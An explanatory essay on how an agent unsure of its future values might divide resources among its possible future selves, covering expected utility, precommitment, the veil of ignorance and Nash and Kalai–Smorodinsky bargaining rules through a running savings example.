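# Bargains among an agent's possible future selves: how they could be struck and whether they hold

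## The problem, and what is needed to follow it

A bargain among possible selves is an idea from decision theory and moral philosophy about how an agent should choose when it does not know who it will become. Its possible selves are the versions of itself that might exist in the future, of which only one will. They may differ in their values, knowledge or luck. A choice today can help some of them at the expense of others, and the agent cannot consult any of them. The proposal is that the agent should choose as if these selves had met and agreed on terms, each trusting the others to keep their side.

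Several fields bear on the idea. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how parties with conflicting interests divide a gain that they can get only by cooperating. Economists who study choice over time have long treated one person as a series of selves who may disagree. In moral philosophy, Marcus Arvan's *Morality, the Problem of Possible Future Selves, and Christmas Parables* derives principles of fairness from an agreement among all of one's possible selves.

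### The savings example

An agent has 100 units of savings and must now divide them irrevocably between two funds, one that pays for research and one that pays for music. In ten years the agent will be either a scientist who values only the research fund (probability 0.6) or a musician who values only the music fund (probability 0.4). How the agent divides the money does not affect which of the two it becomes.

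The conflict arises because the agent must allocate the money now and irrevocably. If the agent could wait ten years, whichever self it became would put all 100 units where it wanted them, and neither self would have a complaint. As it is, every unit the agent puts in the research fund is one the musician will lack if the agent becomes the musician.

Real choices are rarely as simple as the savings example, where the agent must plan around uncertainty about its future values but cannot control what they will be. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who is deciding between the police and a conservation job. She now values conformity only a little more than self-direction, but she expects police work to make her value conformity more. Her choice therefore partly determines the values by which she will later judge it.

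### Utility and expected utility

A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In symbols, the value of an option *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s*, supposing *a*) × U(*a* and *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, P is the agent's degree of belief and U its utility. On the orthodox theory, a rational agent picks an option whose V is at least as high as that of any other.

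In the savings example, *r* is the number of units in research, and each unit in a self's own fund counts as one unit of utility for that self. The expected utility is 0.6*r* + 0.4(100 − *r*) = 40 + 0.2*r*. Each extra unit in research adds 0.2, so the best option is to put all 100 units there, which gives an expected utility of 60, compared with 50 for an even split. But this leaves a 0.4 probability that the agent becomes the musician and has an empty fund.

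The sum treats a unit of music money as worth as much to the musician as a unit of research money is to the scientist, which nothing in the standard theory justifies. Pettigrew compares utilities to temperatures. Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same weather, and multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, still describes the same preferences. If we double the musician's utilities, the expected utility becomes 0.6*r* + 0.8(100 − *r*), or 80 − 0.2*r*, and all the money should now go to music. So a choice of scale that is harmless for a single self can determine how money should be divided between two.

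Pettigrew takes utilities to be real attitudes from which an agent works out its preferences among its options, since people do seem to deliberate in that order. On that view, the agent has to decide how much the scientist's and the musician's values should count, and it cannot get the answer from preferences it has not yet formed. He grants that the agent would not have this problem if utilities were only a summary of its preferences. Its utilities today would then already include how much it cares about what its later selves will want, so it could just consult those.

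### The prisoner's dilemma and Nash equilibrium

Selves with different aims can fail to get what they all want, and the prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of that failure. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the table, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
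|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row therefore does better by defecting whatever Column does. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work, and need not assume that the other is rational.

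A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Players who both cooperate are not in equilibrium, since either one could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to defection.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation devised the game in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. They doubted that equilibria were the natural solutions of games, and their players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, the mathematician after whom the equilibrium is named, responded to a draft of their report that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single one. This difference matters a good deal for selves who may or may not meet again.

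### Dynamic consistency and precommitment

A plan is dynamically consistent if the agent who judged it best at the start still judges it best when its later steps fall due. Suppose someone can have 60 units in ten years or 100 units in eleven, and divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of years until it comes. Today the smaller reward is worth 60/11, about 5.5, and the larger 100/12, about 8.3, so they plan to wait for the larger. In ten years the smaller reward will be worth 60 and the larger only 50, so they will prefer the smaller, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

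The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the first general analysis of such reversals. He showed that for a person to carry out a plan while reconsidering it at every moment, the weight they give to future satisfactions must shrink by the same proportion with each year of delay. If it shrinks by 10 per cent a year, the larger reward in the example beats the smaller by a ratio of 90 to 60, whatever date they are compared from. Under any other pattern of discounting, the person will generally depart from the original plan.

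An agent precommits when it acts now to remove a later option or attach a penalty to it. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Strotz took his university salary in twelve monthly payments when he could have had it in nine, and gave up the interest he could have earned on the earlier payments. He thought people would bind themselves far more often if they were less unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, because this uncertainty makes it worth giving something up to keep options open. The agent in the savings example has the same uncertainty but still has to bind itself.

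An agent who cannot precommit may instead predict what its later selves will do and adopt only a plan they will follow. Strotz called this consistent planning, and philosophers now call it sophisticated choice. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, counts sophisticated choosers as dynamically consistent because they never abandon a plan they have adopted. But they may have had to pass over the plan they liked best because they foresaw that they would not keep to it, and that plan was not dynamically consistent in the stricter sense given above.

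### Possible selves, successive selves and copies

The scientist and the musician are possible selves. One of them will exist and the other never will.

Successive selves are the same agent at different times. All of them exist, and the earlier ones can affect the later ones. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest in music and took up particle physics. Her case resembles the savings example, except that the would-be musician was a real person with real hopes, who could have signed contracts or spent the money for the physics degree. Strotz compares successive selves to brothers who live off a family estate. Each year the oldest brother decides how to divide the proceeds, then dies, and the next oldest takes over. Each has favourites and knows that another brother will soon control his arrangements.

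Copies exist and face the same choice, but they cannot tell themselves apart or communicate. For example, two exact duplicates of one person might sit in separate rooms and play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each one's choice affects the other's payoff, but neither can make a promise or find out afterwards who helped them.

These differences determine which motives for cooperation are available. The familiar way out of the prisoner's dilemma is to repeat it, so that each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Nash described the simplest such strategy in his comments to Flood and Dresher, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *p*. Against a player with this strategy, steady cooperation earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). Defection earns 5 once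 and 1 a round after that, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is at least one half.

Successive selves can sometimes use this mechanism, because a self that breaks a resolution gives later selves a reason to expect more broken resolutions. Possible selves cannot use it, because they have no chance of another round. If the scientist comes to exist, the musician never will, and so cannot reward or punish the scientist. Whatever leads the scientist to honour a bargain with the musician must therefore be something other than the musician's response.

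### Three questions for any bargain

To strike a bargain of this kind, the parties have to know what each would get without one, which is their fallback, and how much weight each carries. In the savings example, it is not obvious what the musician's probability of 0.4 means. It could be a claim on part of the money, or it could only determine how much the agent should count the musician's losses. The division of the savings depends on which it is.

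Once the terms are fixed, the savings example poses no further difficulty, because one agent makes one decision and nobody has to do anything afterwards. That changes if a patron who is a good judge of character offers the agent a scheme. The patron will ask whichever self arrives to give up 20 units from its fund, and that self will be free to refuse. The patron will also add 50 units to its fund, but only if the patron has already judged that the *other* self would have given up the 20. If both selves would pay, whichever one arrives gains 30 units. If neither would, nobody gains anything. A self that refuses when its counterpart would have paid gains 50, and one that pays when its counterpart would have refused loses 20. These payoffs have the same order as those in the prisoner's dilemma.

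Now it matters whether the selves reason alike. If the scientist can assume that the musician would have reached the same conclusion, whatever it is, then the only possible results are a gain of 30 and no gain, and paying looks sensible. This is the symmetry assumption, and it is easy to accept for exact copies. It is harder to accept for a scientist and a musician who have spent ten years acquiring different values and habits of thought, and the scientist has no way of checking it.

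The last question is why a self should keep the bargain once it knows who it is. When the patron asks the scientist for 20 units, the patron has already decided whether to add the 50, based on what the musician would have done, so the scientist gains nothing by paying. The scientist therefore has a reason to refuse, even though the agent had good reason to want both selves to pay before the outcome was known. A bargain is self-enforcing if each self has reason to keep it when its turn comes, without outside enforcement, and this one does not look self-enforcing.

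Philosophers know the difficulty from Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes one day of painful illness. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reward left for drinking, and someone who foresees this will struggle to form the intention. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a rational person drinks. They think being rational means deliberating in the way that serves one best overall, and people who deliberate by sticking to good plans get the million. Other philosophers find that conclusion absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports no general agreement on it.

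It is also unclear whether the later self has any obligation to comply. The philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines someone who goes to a conference in a beautiful city on the understanding that she will work in the evenings, but who no longer sees the point of working once she arrives. If her earlier self counts as another person, that person never consulted her. She is then like a farmer whose neighbour harvested her field while she napped, and she may return the favour but does not have to. If her earlier self is the same person, then she has changed her mind, and people who change their minds may normally change their plans. The scientist whom the patron asks for 20 units can use the first argument unchanged. The second fits less well, because the scientist need not have changed its mind about the scheme and may only have learned which side of the scheme it is on.

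## Choosing the parties and the moment of agreement

The scientist can owe the musician something only if one of them can benefit the other, and it is not obvious how either could. So the agent has to know how one could benefit the other before it asks what terms they would accept.

### How one possible self can benefit another

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, doubts that an agent can bargain with the selves it might have been. He imagines that a being with great powers of prediction tells you there was an even chance you would have been born with quite different values, which you find stupid. Armstrong thinks you would gain nothing by promoting those values. If the two sets of values had negotiated before either version of you existed, each might have agreed to help the other, as insurance against being the one that never came to exist. But you could never have made that agreement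 yourself, because by the time you existed, chance had already settled the matter in favour of your values.

The scientist and the musician are in a better position because they share an earlier self. The agent who holds the 100 units today does not yet know which of them it will become, but it can act for both, and it has to, because the choice cannot wait until it finds out. Every unit it puts into music benefits the musician, if that is who it becomes. The scientist contributes nothing to this, so the "bargain" is a way of working out how the present agent should choose.

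Suppose instead that the agent could move money between the funds later, losing a fraction *c* of whatever it moved. If it puts *r* units in research today, the scientist would end up with 100 − *c*(100 − *r*) units in research, and the musician with 100 − *cr* in music. When *c* is 1, any money moved is lost, which gives the same outcomes as the original example. When *c* is 0.1, the musician ends up with 90 even if the agent put everything in research, so the selves have only 10 units to bargain over. When *c* is 0, each self gets 100 whatever the agent does today, and no bargain is needed. The best irrevocable division has an expected utility of 60, so the agent should be willing to pay any flat fee below 40 units to be able to move the money later without loss.

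An outsider who responds to the agent's predicted policy can also pass a benefit from one possible self to another. In the patron's scheme, the musician receives 50 units because the patron predicts that the scientist would have given up 20, even though the scientist never appears. If the patron is right with probability *q* and both selves would pay, whichever one arrives gains 50*q* − 20 on average. If neither would pay, the patron still adds the 50 by mistake with probability 1 − *q*, for an average gain of 50(1 − *q*). Paying is therefore the better policy when *q* is above 0.7.

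Armstrong discusses a similar case, counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks for $100 after a coin has landed the wrong way for the agent. He agrees that an agent with time to think ahead should turn itself into one that pays. But he thinks an agent that first considers the matter after the coin has landed has no reason to do so, because it can no longer profit. He allows that such an agent may still gain by agreeing if the predictor works by simulating it and it cannot tell whether it is the simulation, or if a large network of other agents enforces such agreements.

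Selves who exist together or in sequence can help each other more directly. If the agent were sure to be a scientist for ten years and then a musician, the scientist could save money for music. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can now irreversibly commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He would like to, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Fernando's earlier self can bind his later self, who will exist and could resent the decision. We cannot infer from Fernando's obligations to his retired self what a scientist owes to a musician who never existed.

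Finally, a possible self may care about what happens in worlds where it does not exist. So far, the scientist has wanted money to go to research only if the agent becomes a scientist. Suppose it also wants research to flourish in the world where the agent becomes a musician. Then a musician who supports research gives the scientist something it values, and the scientist can do the same for the musician by supporting music. Armstrong thinks such deals make sense if the other worlds are real, as modal realism holds, and if the agent cares about them. He sees no philosophical difference between other worlds and parts of our own world that we can never affect.

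Most people's concerns probably do not reach that far, and *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006) gives a reason to leave such concerns out of prudence even when they do. Suppose someone will prefer being single if they marry, and being married if they stay single. Bykvist holds that their feelings about a life count only if they have them while leading it. On this view, the scientist's opinion of the musician's life does not affect how well that life goes for the agent. The scientist could still care about research in other worlds for moral reasons, but the agent cannot assume that it will.

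### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

An agent dividing its savings between the scientist and the musician is behind a veil of ignorance, because it doesn't know which of them it will become. Moral philosophers use the veil to work out fair rules for a society, and they disagree about how a person behind it should choose.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, defends a model that he first proposed in the 1950s. A person compares two social systems on the assumption that they have the same chance of taking the place of each of the *n* members of society, tastes included. The expected utility of a system is then

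(1/*n*) × *u*₁ + (1/*n*) × *u*₂ + … + (1/*n*) × *u*ₙ,

where *u*₁ is the utility of the first member, and so on. This sum is the average utility of the members, so a chooser who cares only about their own prospects will pick the system with the highest average.

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made the veil famous, thought the chooser should secure the worst position instead. Decision theorists call this rule maximin: compare the worst outcomes of the options and take the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls did not recommend it for everyday life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives the three conditions under which he thought it rational:

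- The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The maximin option guarantees something acceptable, and the chooser cares relatively little about gains beyond that.
- Every other option could lead to something the chooser could not live with.

The choice behind Rawls's veil of ignorance also permanently fixes the basic structure of society. Rawls thought that people who would gamble their religious freedom for a chance of other benefits did not take their religion seriously.

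In the savings example, the maximin division is 50 units for each fund, since any other division leaves one self with less than 50. With Harsanyi's equal chances, every division has an expected utility of 50, so none is better than another. With the agent's real probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, putting everything in research has the highest expected utility.

One of Harsanyi's arguments against maximin is about a single person's possible futures. Someone in New York can take a tedious job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires the New York job however unlikely a crash may be. Maximin would likewise give half the savings to music even if the chance of becoming a musician were one in a million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that such examples show only that maximin is usually irrational,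 and that in most everyday choices we can make up our losses later. That helps Rawls a little here, since the agent cannot take back its division of the savings. But people still fly, even though a passenger cannot make up for a crash either.

Whether Rawls's other two conditions hold depends on what the money is for. They fail if each extra unit matters as much to a self with 90 units as to a self with 10. Suppose instead that each self needs 30 units to do the work it cares about most and has little use for more. Then any division that leaves both funds with at least 30 guarantees an acceptable life, while putting everything in research risks an unacceptable one. An expected-utility maximiser would also choose such a division. If a self's utility is 100 with at least 30 units and 0 with fewer, its expected utility is 100 under such a division and 60 if everything goes to research. Harsanyi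 claims that maximin is reasonable only where it leads to roughly the same choices as maximising expected utility.

### What changes when the positions are one's own

Rawls objected to using probabilities that do not rest on empirical evidence, and the parties behind his veil have no evidence about who they will be. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* notes that much of the debate is about whether he can plausibly deny them probabilities. An agent thinking about its own future does have evidence, from how its values have changed before and from what happened to people like it. Pettigrew, who spent years deciding whether to adopt a child, had watched some of his friends come to value different things when they became parents. The savings agent's odds of 0.6 and 0.4 are an estimate from such evidence, so the agent does not need Harsanyi's 1/*n*. Rawls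 later said that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor role in his argument, so known odds do not defeat the argument where his other conditions hold.

Pettigrew's own rule for choosing uses such probabilities. He values each state of the world by a weighted average of the utilities of the selves who exist in that state, and then averages over states:

V(*a*) = Σ P(*s*, supposing *a*) × [α₁U₁(*a* and *s*) + … + αₙUₙ(*a* and *s*)].

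Here U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the agent's successive selves in state *s*, and the α's are their weights, which add up to 1. If only the self who arrives in ten years has any weight, the formula becomes the familiar 0.6*r* + 0.4(100 − *r*). The musician's values count only in the state where the agent becomes a musician. Pettigrew uses the agent's present probabilities because all its selves want to get the facts right, so none can object to its best current estimate, though they could object if the agent considered only its present values.

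Equal weights might still have a moral basis. Harsanyi says his equal chances can also express the principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight, and facts about the odds do not refute a moral principle. But the principle is hard to extend to people who may never exist. Another post in the *Acausal trade* series describes a thought experiment in which disembodied souls negotiate before the universe begins, each representing an agent who might come to exist. If all the souls have equal weight, an agent's weight presumably drops from full to zero when its chance of existing goes from tiny to none. Weighting each soul by its agent's probability of existing removes this jump. An agent choosing for its possible selves needs some such rule, because it could keep listing less and less likely selves indefinitely.

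Averaging is also easier to accept among one's own possible selves than among citizens. A society that maximises average utility may leave some people badly off so that others can prosper. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* contrasts a one-person case with a two-person case in which one of the two faces only the risk of a burden. If the agent puts everything into research and becomes a musician, it has lost its own gamble, and no scientist is living well at its expense. Some philosophers doubt that this settles the question. Harvard's *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (2026) announces an article by David O'Brien about a case with two possible people, only one of whom will ever exist. The title indicates that O'Brien thinks the comparison between them can matter.

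A common objection to Rawls is that his parties do not really make an agreement. They all have the same information and interests, so their choice is just one person's choice. In the savings example, one person really is choosing, but this is not a problem because the money belongs to that one agent. The agent also knows more than Rawls's parties, since it knows what each self would value and is unsure only which one it will become. Harsanyi's chooser has to imagine having someone else's upbringing and tastes, whereas the agent may actually acquire the musician's.

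An agent that knows the odds must still decide whether to guarantee the musician a minimum. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that Rawls and Harsanyi start from different moral ideals, and that neither has simply made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's framework models autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's enforces an ideal of impersonality. An agent could accept the odds of 0.6 and 0.4 and still think it owes something to each person it might become.

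### The value of agreeing before the outcome is known

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that parties who share a risk often do best by making a deal before they learn who will win. It is mainly about deals that people or states might make before a very rapid advance in AI. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of dominating the other, and the winner will control 10,000 units of resources while the loser controls 1.

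Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so the expected utility of the contest is 2, the same as the utility of a guaranteed 100 units. A deal to share the resources equally would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

If one side's chance of winning is *p*, it values the contest at 10^(4*p*) units and its rival values the contest at 10^(4(1 − *p*)). Subtracting both amounts from 10,000 gives the surplus, the amount left to share once each side has enough to prefer a deal.

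| Favourite's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 3,688 |
| 0.99 | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, and tomorrow's news will make one side or the other a 90 per cent favourite. Whichever way the news goes, the two sides lose 3,784 units of surplus by waiting for it. Forethought shows that, on average, waiting never increases the surplus, whatever the starting odds. If both sides reason well from the same information, today's probability is the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow. Surplus is a concave function of this probability, so the gains when the odds become more even cannot outweigh the losses when they become less even. A favourite might still want to wait so that it can bargain from a stronger position. The weaker side can then offer it a larger share now, taken from the surplus that delay would destroy.

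The argument depends on these rivals being separate parties. Both exist whoever wins, so the winner can give the loser 5,000 units. Suppose instead that a single agent will end up with either 10,000 units or 1. It also values the gamble at 100 and would much prefer a certain 5,000. But its lucky self cannot send anything to its unlucky self, because only one of them will exist. The agent needs an insurer to take about half its winnings if it is lucky and make up its losses if it is not.

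The savings agent can hedge without an insurer by putting money in both funds. If each self's utility is the logarithm of the units in its own fund, the best division is 60 for research and 40 for music. This is as good as a guarantee of 51 units in whichever fund the agent turns out to want, while a division of 99 and 1 is equivalent to a guarantee of only about 16. The agent therefore has a reason to divide the money if it must choose now, but not to choose early if it could wait and still move the money. The rivals lose by waiting because the eventual winner has no reason to share with a loser who still needs the resources. The savings agent doesn't face this problem, because if it becomes a scientist, there is no musician who still needs the money.

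The patron's scheme is closer to the rivals' deal. If the agent can bind itself to pay before the patron judges its character, whichever self arrives gains 30. Once the patron has judged, paying gains the agent nothing. So agreeing early benefits a single agent when someone else will respond to its commitments.

The argument also applies if the parties already exist inside the agent. *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (Wei Dai, 2014) describes Tom, who cares about everyone's welfare however far in the future, and Eve, who cares about herself and mostly about the near future. They think it equally likely that the universe can support a vast amount of computation or a much smaller amount. They agree that Tom will give Eve his entire $1 million if the amount is small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is vast. Both gain in expectation, because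 Tom thinks resources matter far more in the vast universe.

Dai then supposes that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right makes decisions through an imaginary parliament, with a group of delegates for each theory. The delegates could trade votes as Tom and Eve trade money. Since the universe now seems to be of the smaller kind, delegates who care little about the far future would have taken control. This made Dai more sceptical of the parliament model, but a ban on trading could lead the person to choose one option when every delegate prefers another. One commenter replied that the person needs no deal, because evidence of a vast universe would be a reason to give more to long-term causes anyway. The scientist and the musician are delegates of this kind only if the agent already holds some of the values of each.

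### The case for waiting

The main objection Forethought considers is that people may make irreversible decisions before they are wise enough. They might realise later that their reasoning was poor given what they knew at the time, which is different from regretting the loss of a fair bet. Someone might sign away a claim to future wealth because they cannot imagine wanting more than they have, and later think of many good uses for it. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

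The savings agent could make a similar mistake. It may have only a crude idea of what a musician would do with the money, and its estimate of 0.4 may reflect a passing mood. Reflection would help with both problems. Ideally, the agent would learn as much as it could about what each self would want and settle the terms before it found out which self it was becoming. But it cannot always learn one without the other. If it spends a year playing in a band, it will learn what musicians need and also whether it is likely to become one.

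The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the money can still be moved, because the agent then loses nothing by reflecting first. When there is a real deadline, the agent can reflect only until then. In the patron case, it has to weigh the 30 units it could secure against the chance that it has misunderstood the scheme.

Forethought leans towards allowing the most promising early deals, with safeguards. People might have to show they understand a deal before entering it, or might be able to stake only a limited part of their future resources, such as 10 per cent. A single agent can easily adopt such a limit. Forethought also suggests letting an impartial judge cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made, or setting a date for renegotiation, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did by providing for a review after 30 years. But it warns that whichever party is stronger by then will get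 better terms. The problem is worse for possible selves, because only one of them would be there to renegotiate.

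## Setting the terms: weights, fallbacks and bargaining rules

An agent dividing its savings today needs a rule for how much each possible future self should get. Even in this simple case, research gets anywhere from 50 to all 100 units, depending on which standard rule the agent uses.

### The savings example under each rule

As before, maximising expected utility puts all 100 units in research if every unit counts for as much as the last. Suppose instead that each self's utility is the square root of the units in its fund, so that extra units matter less and less. With *r* units in research, the agent then maximises

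0.6√*r* + 0.4√(100 − *r*).

At the best division, moving a little money either way makes no difference, so 0.6/√*r* = 0.4/√(100 − *r*). Squaring and rearranging gives *r*/(100 − *r*) = 2.25, so *r* is about 69.

The Nash bargaining rule multiplies the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Assume for now that neither fund gets anything if there is no agreement. With the selves' probabilities as exponents, the agent maximises

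*r*^0.6 × (100 − *r*)^0.4.

This product and its logarithm peak at the same point, where 0.6/*r* = 0.4/(100 − *r*), so *r* is 60. With equal exponents, *r* is 50.

In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that instead gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. Each fund could receive up to 100 units, so *r*/100 = (100 − *r*)/100, and *r* is 50 whatever the probabilities are.

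Now suppose the agent's bank will put 20 units in research and keep the rest if it receives no instructions. The scientist's fallback is 20 and the musician's is still 0, which leaves 80 units to bargain over. The weighted Nash rule maximises (*r* − 20)^0.6 × (100 − *r*)^0.4, so the scientist gets its 20 plus 60 per cent of the 80, or 68 in all. Each self can gain at most 80 without pushing the other below its fallback, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires (*r* − 20)/80 = (100 − *r*)/80, which gives *r* = 60.

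| Rule | Research/music, no fallback | Research/music, research fallback of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, linear | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| Expected utility, square root | 69/31 | 69/31 |
| Nash, weighted by probability | 60/40 | 68/32 |
| Nash, equal weights | 50/50 | 60/40 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50/50 | 60/40 |

In an expected-utility calculation, the musician's probability of 0.4 determines how much the agent counts the musician's losses, and the musician may still end up with nothing. Under the weighted Nash rule, the same probability gives the musician 40 per cent of whatever there is to share, as long as both utilities are linear. If only the musician's utility is a square root, the agent maximises *r*^0.6 × (100 − *r*)^0.2 and the musician's share falls to 25. The rule gives the musician less because a self whose needs are quickly met loses little utility by giving up its last units.

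### Where the fallback comes from

When wage talks fail, the workers and the firm each earn some definite amount. The scientist and the musician hold no talks, so it is hard to say what would happen if their talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) face the same difficulty in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They treat the moral theories an agent is unsure about as bargaining parties, each weighted by the agent's degree of belief in it. Since the bargaining is only a metaphor, they look for whichever fallback gives sensible results. Their candidates include the worst outcome each party could get, the result of doing nothing, and a lottery that lets one party decide everything, with each party's chance equal to its weight.

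In the savings example, using each self's worst outcome, an empty fund, as the fallback gives the 60/40 division. The lottery fallback would put all the money in research with probability 0.6 and in music with probability 0.4. If utility is linear, the scientist expects 60 units from the lottery and the musician 40, and no division is better for both. If utility is the square root of the money received, the lottery is worth 6 to the scientist and 4 to the musician, while a 60/40 division is worth about 7.7 and 6.3, so both can gain by agreeing. The weighted Nash rule then gives the scientist about 65 units of money and the musician about 35.

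A more natural fallback may be whatever the agent would have done if it had never thought about bargains. An agent with linear utilities would have put everything into research. That already gives the scientist all it could want, so it would lose from any unit given to the musician. Anyone who thinks these selves have a bargain to strike must therefore explain why the agent's ordinary choice is not the fallback.

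Taking the worst available outcome as the fallback has its own drawback, which is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker torn between a theory on which all sentient animals count and one on which only humans do. The grant-maker can fund cash transfers, worth 10 on both theories, the eradication of a disease, worth 15 on the first and 9 on the second, or a vegan leaflet campaign, worth 20 and 0. If the theories are equally likely, the fallbacks are 10 and 0, and the Nash rule selects the disease project, with a product of 5 × 9. Then someone applies for money to inject rats with random chemicals, which is worth −50 and 0. The first theory's fallback drops to −50, and cash transfers now win, with a product of 60 × 10 against 65 × 9 for the disease project. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by setting the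 fallback without counting options that are worse on every theory than some alternative.

A very bad fallback can also outweigh a high probability. Suppose the musician has a probability of only 0.01, but the scientist would suffer a loss equivalent to 10,000 units without a deal. The agent then maximises (*r* + 10,000)^0.99 × (100 − *r*)^0.01, which it does by giving the musician all 100 units. The scientist needs a deal so badly that it accepts any terms. That might be a fair prediction of how real negotiators would behave, but it is a poor reason for an agent to divide its own money that way, particularly if the agent chose the fallback itself.

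*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers fallbacks for agents who are too far apart in the universe to affect one another but might still cooperate because they reason alike. The obvious fallback is what each would do if it pursued only its own values. Nash suggested another in 1953, in which each party picks the threat that would most improve its share of the final deal. In one of Treutlein's examples, this leaves a player with 2.5 when it would have had 3 with no threats and no deal. Treutlein doubts that rational agents should give in to such coercion, and thinks that threats matter even less when the parties never communicate. Threats also matter less between the scientist and the musician, since neither can do anything to the other.

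### Nash's axioms

In 1950 Nash derived his rule from conditions that any reasonable settlement should meet. In Treutlein's version there are five:

- *Individual rationality:* no party does worse than its fallback.
- *Pareto optimality:* no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- *Invariance to scale:* multiplying a party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the outcome.
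- *Anonymity:* the outcome does not depend on which party has which name.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

Anonymity is the most doubtful of these conditions for possible selves, because it rules out giving the scientist more because it is more probable. Without anonymity, the other conditions allow any set of positive exponents as weights, so they do not determine which weights to use. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) defines a rule for every set of weights and treats Nash's original as the special case in which the weights are equal.

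Invariance to scale is attractive because the division no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling the musician's utilities reverses the expected-utility division, but it multiplies every Nash product by the same number, so the weighted division stays at 60/40. However, the rule would still give the musician 40 units even if the musician were a casual player who hardly cared whether the music fund was empty, while an empty research fund would devastate the scientist. If comparisons like this make sense, the rule leaves out relevant information that the agent has.

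The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates the last condition. If the research fund can accept at most 60 units, the scientist's best possible gain drops to 60, so *r*/60 = (100 − *r*)/100 and *r* falls from 50 to 37.5, even though 50 is within the limit. The weighted Nash division is still available and does not change. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an old objection by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a party whose best hope changes may reasonably aim for something different. That seems more plausible for people who bargain with hopes about the outcome than for possible future selves, who never actually bargain.

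Nash's rule also has support from models of haggling. In Ariel Rubinstein's, the best known, two players take turns making offers, and each refusal risks ending the talks. As this risk shrinks to zero, the players' best strategies lead to the Nash outcome. An agent planning for its possible selves cannot appeal to this result, because those selves make no offers. Treutlein suggests that the axioms are more useful than these models for parties who cannot talk. If each party looks for a simple and well-supported rule, they may all settle on the same one.

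### Probabilities as weights

Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten gave a reason for using probabilities as exponents in 1972. They considered two negotiators who are each unsure what the other is like. A seller might not know, for example, whether a buyer is eager or reluctant. Harsanyi and Selten treated every type that a negotiator might be as a separate party. Their rule maximises

Π (*x*ₜ − *d*ₜ)^*p*(*t*),

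where Π means that we multiply over all the types *t*, *x*ₜ is the utility type *t* can expect from the agreement, *d*ₜ is its fallback and *p*(*t*) is its probability before anyone learns their type. The savings agent is like one such negotiator with two types and nobody on the other side, and the formula then gives the 60/40 division.

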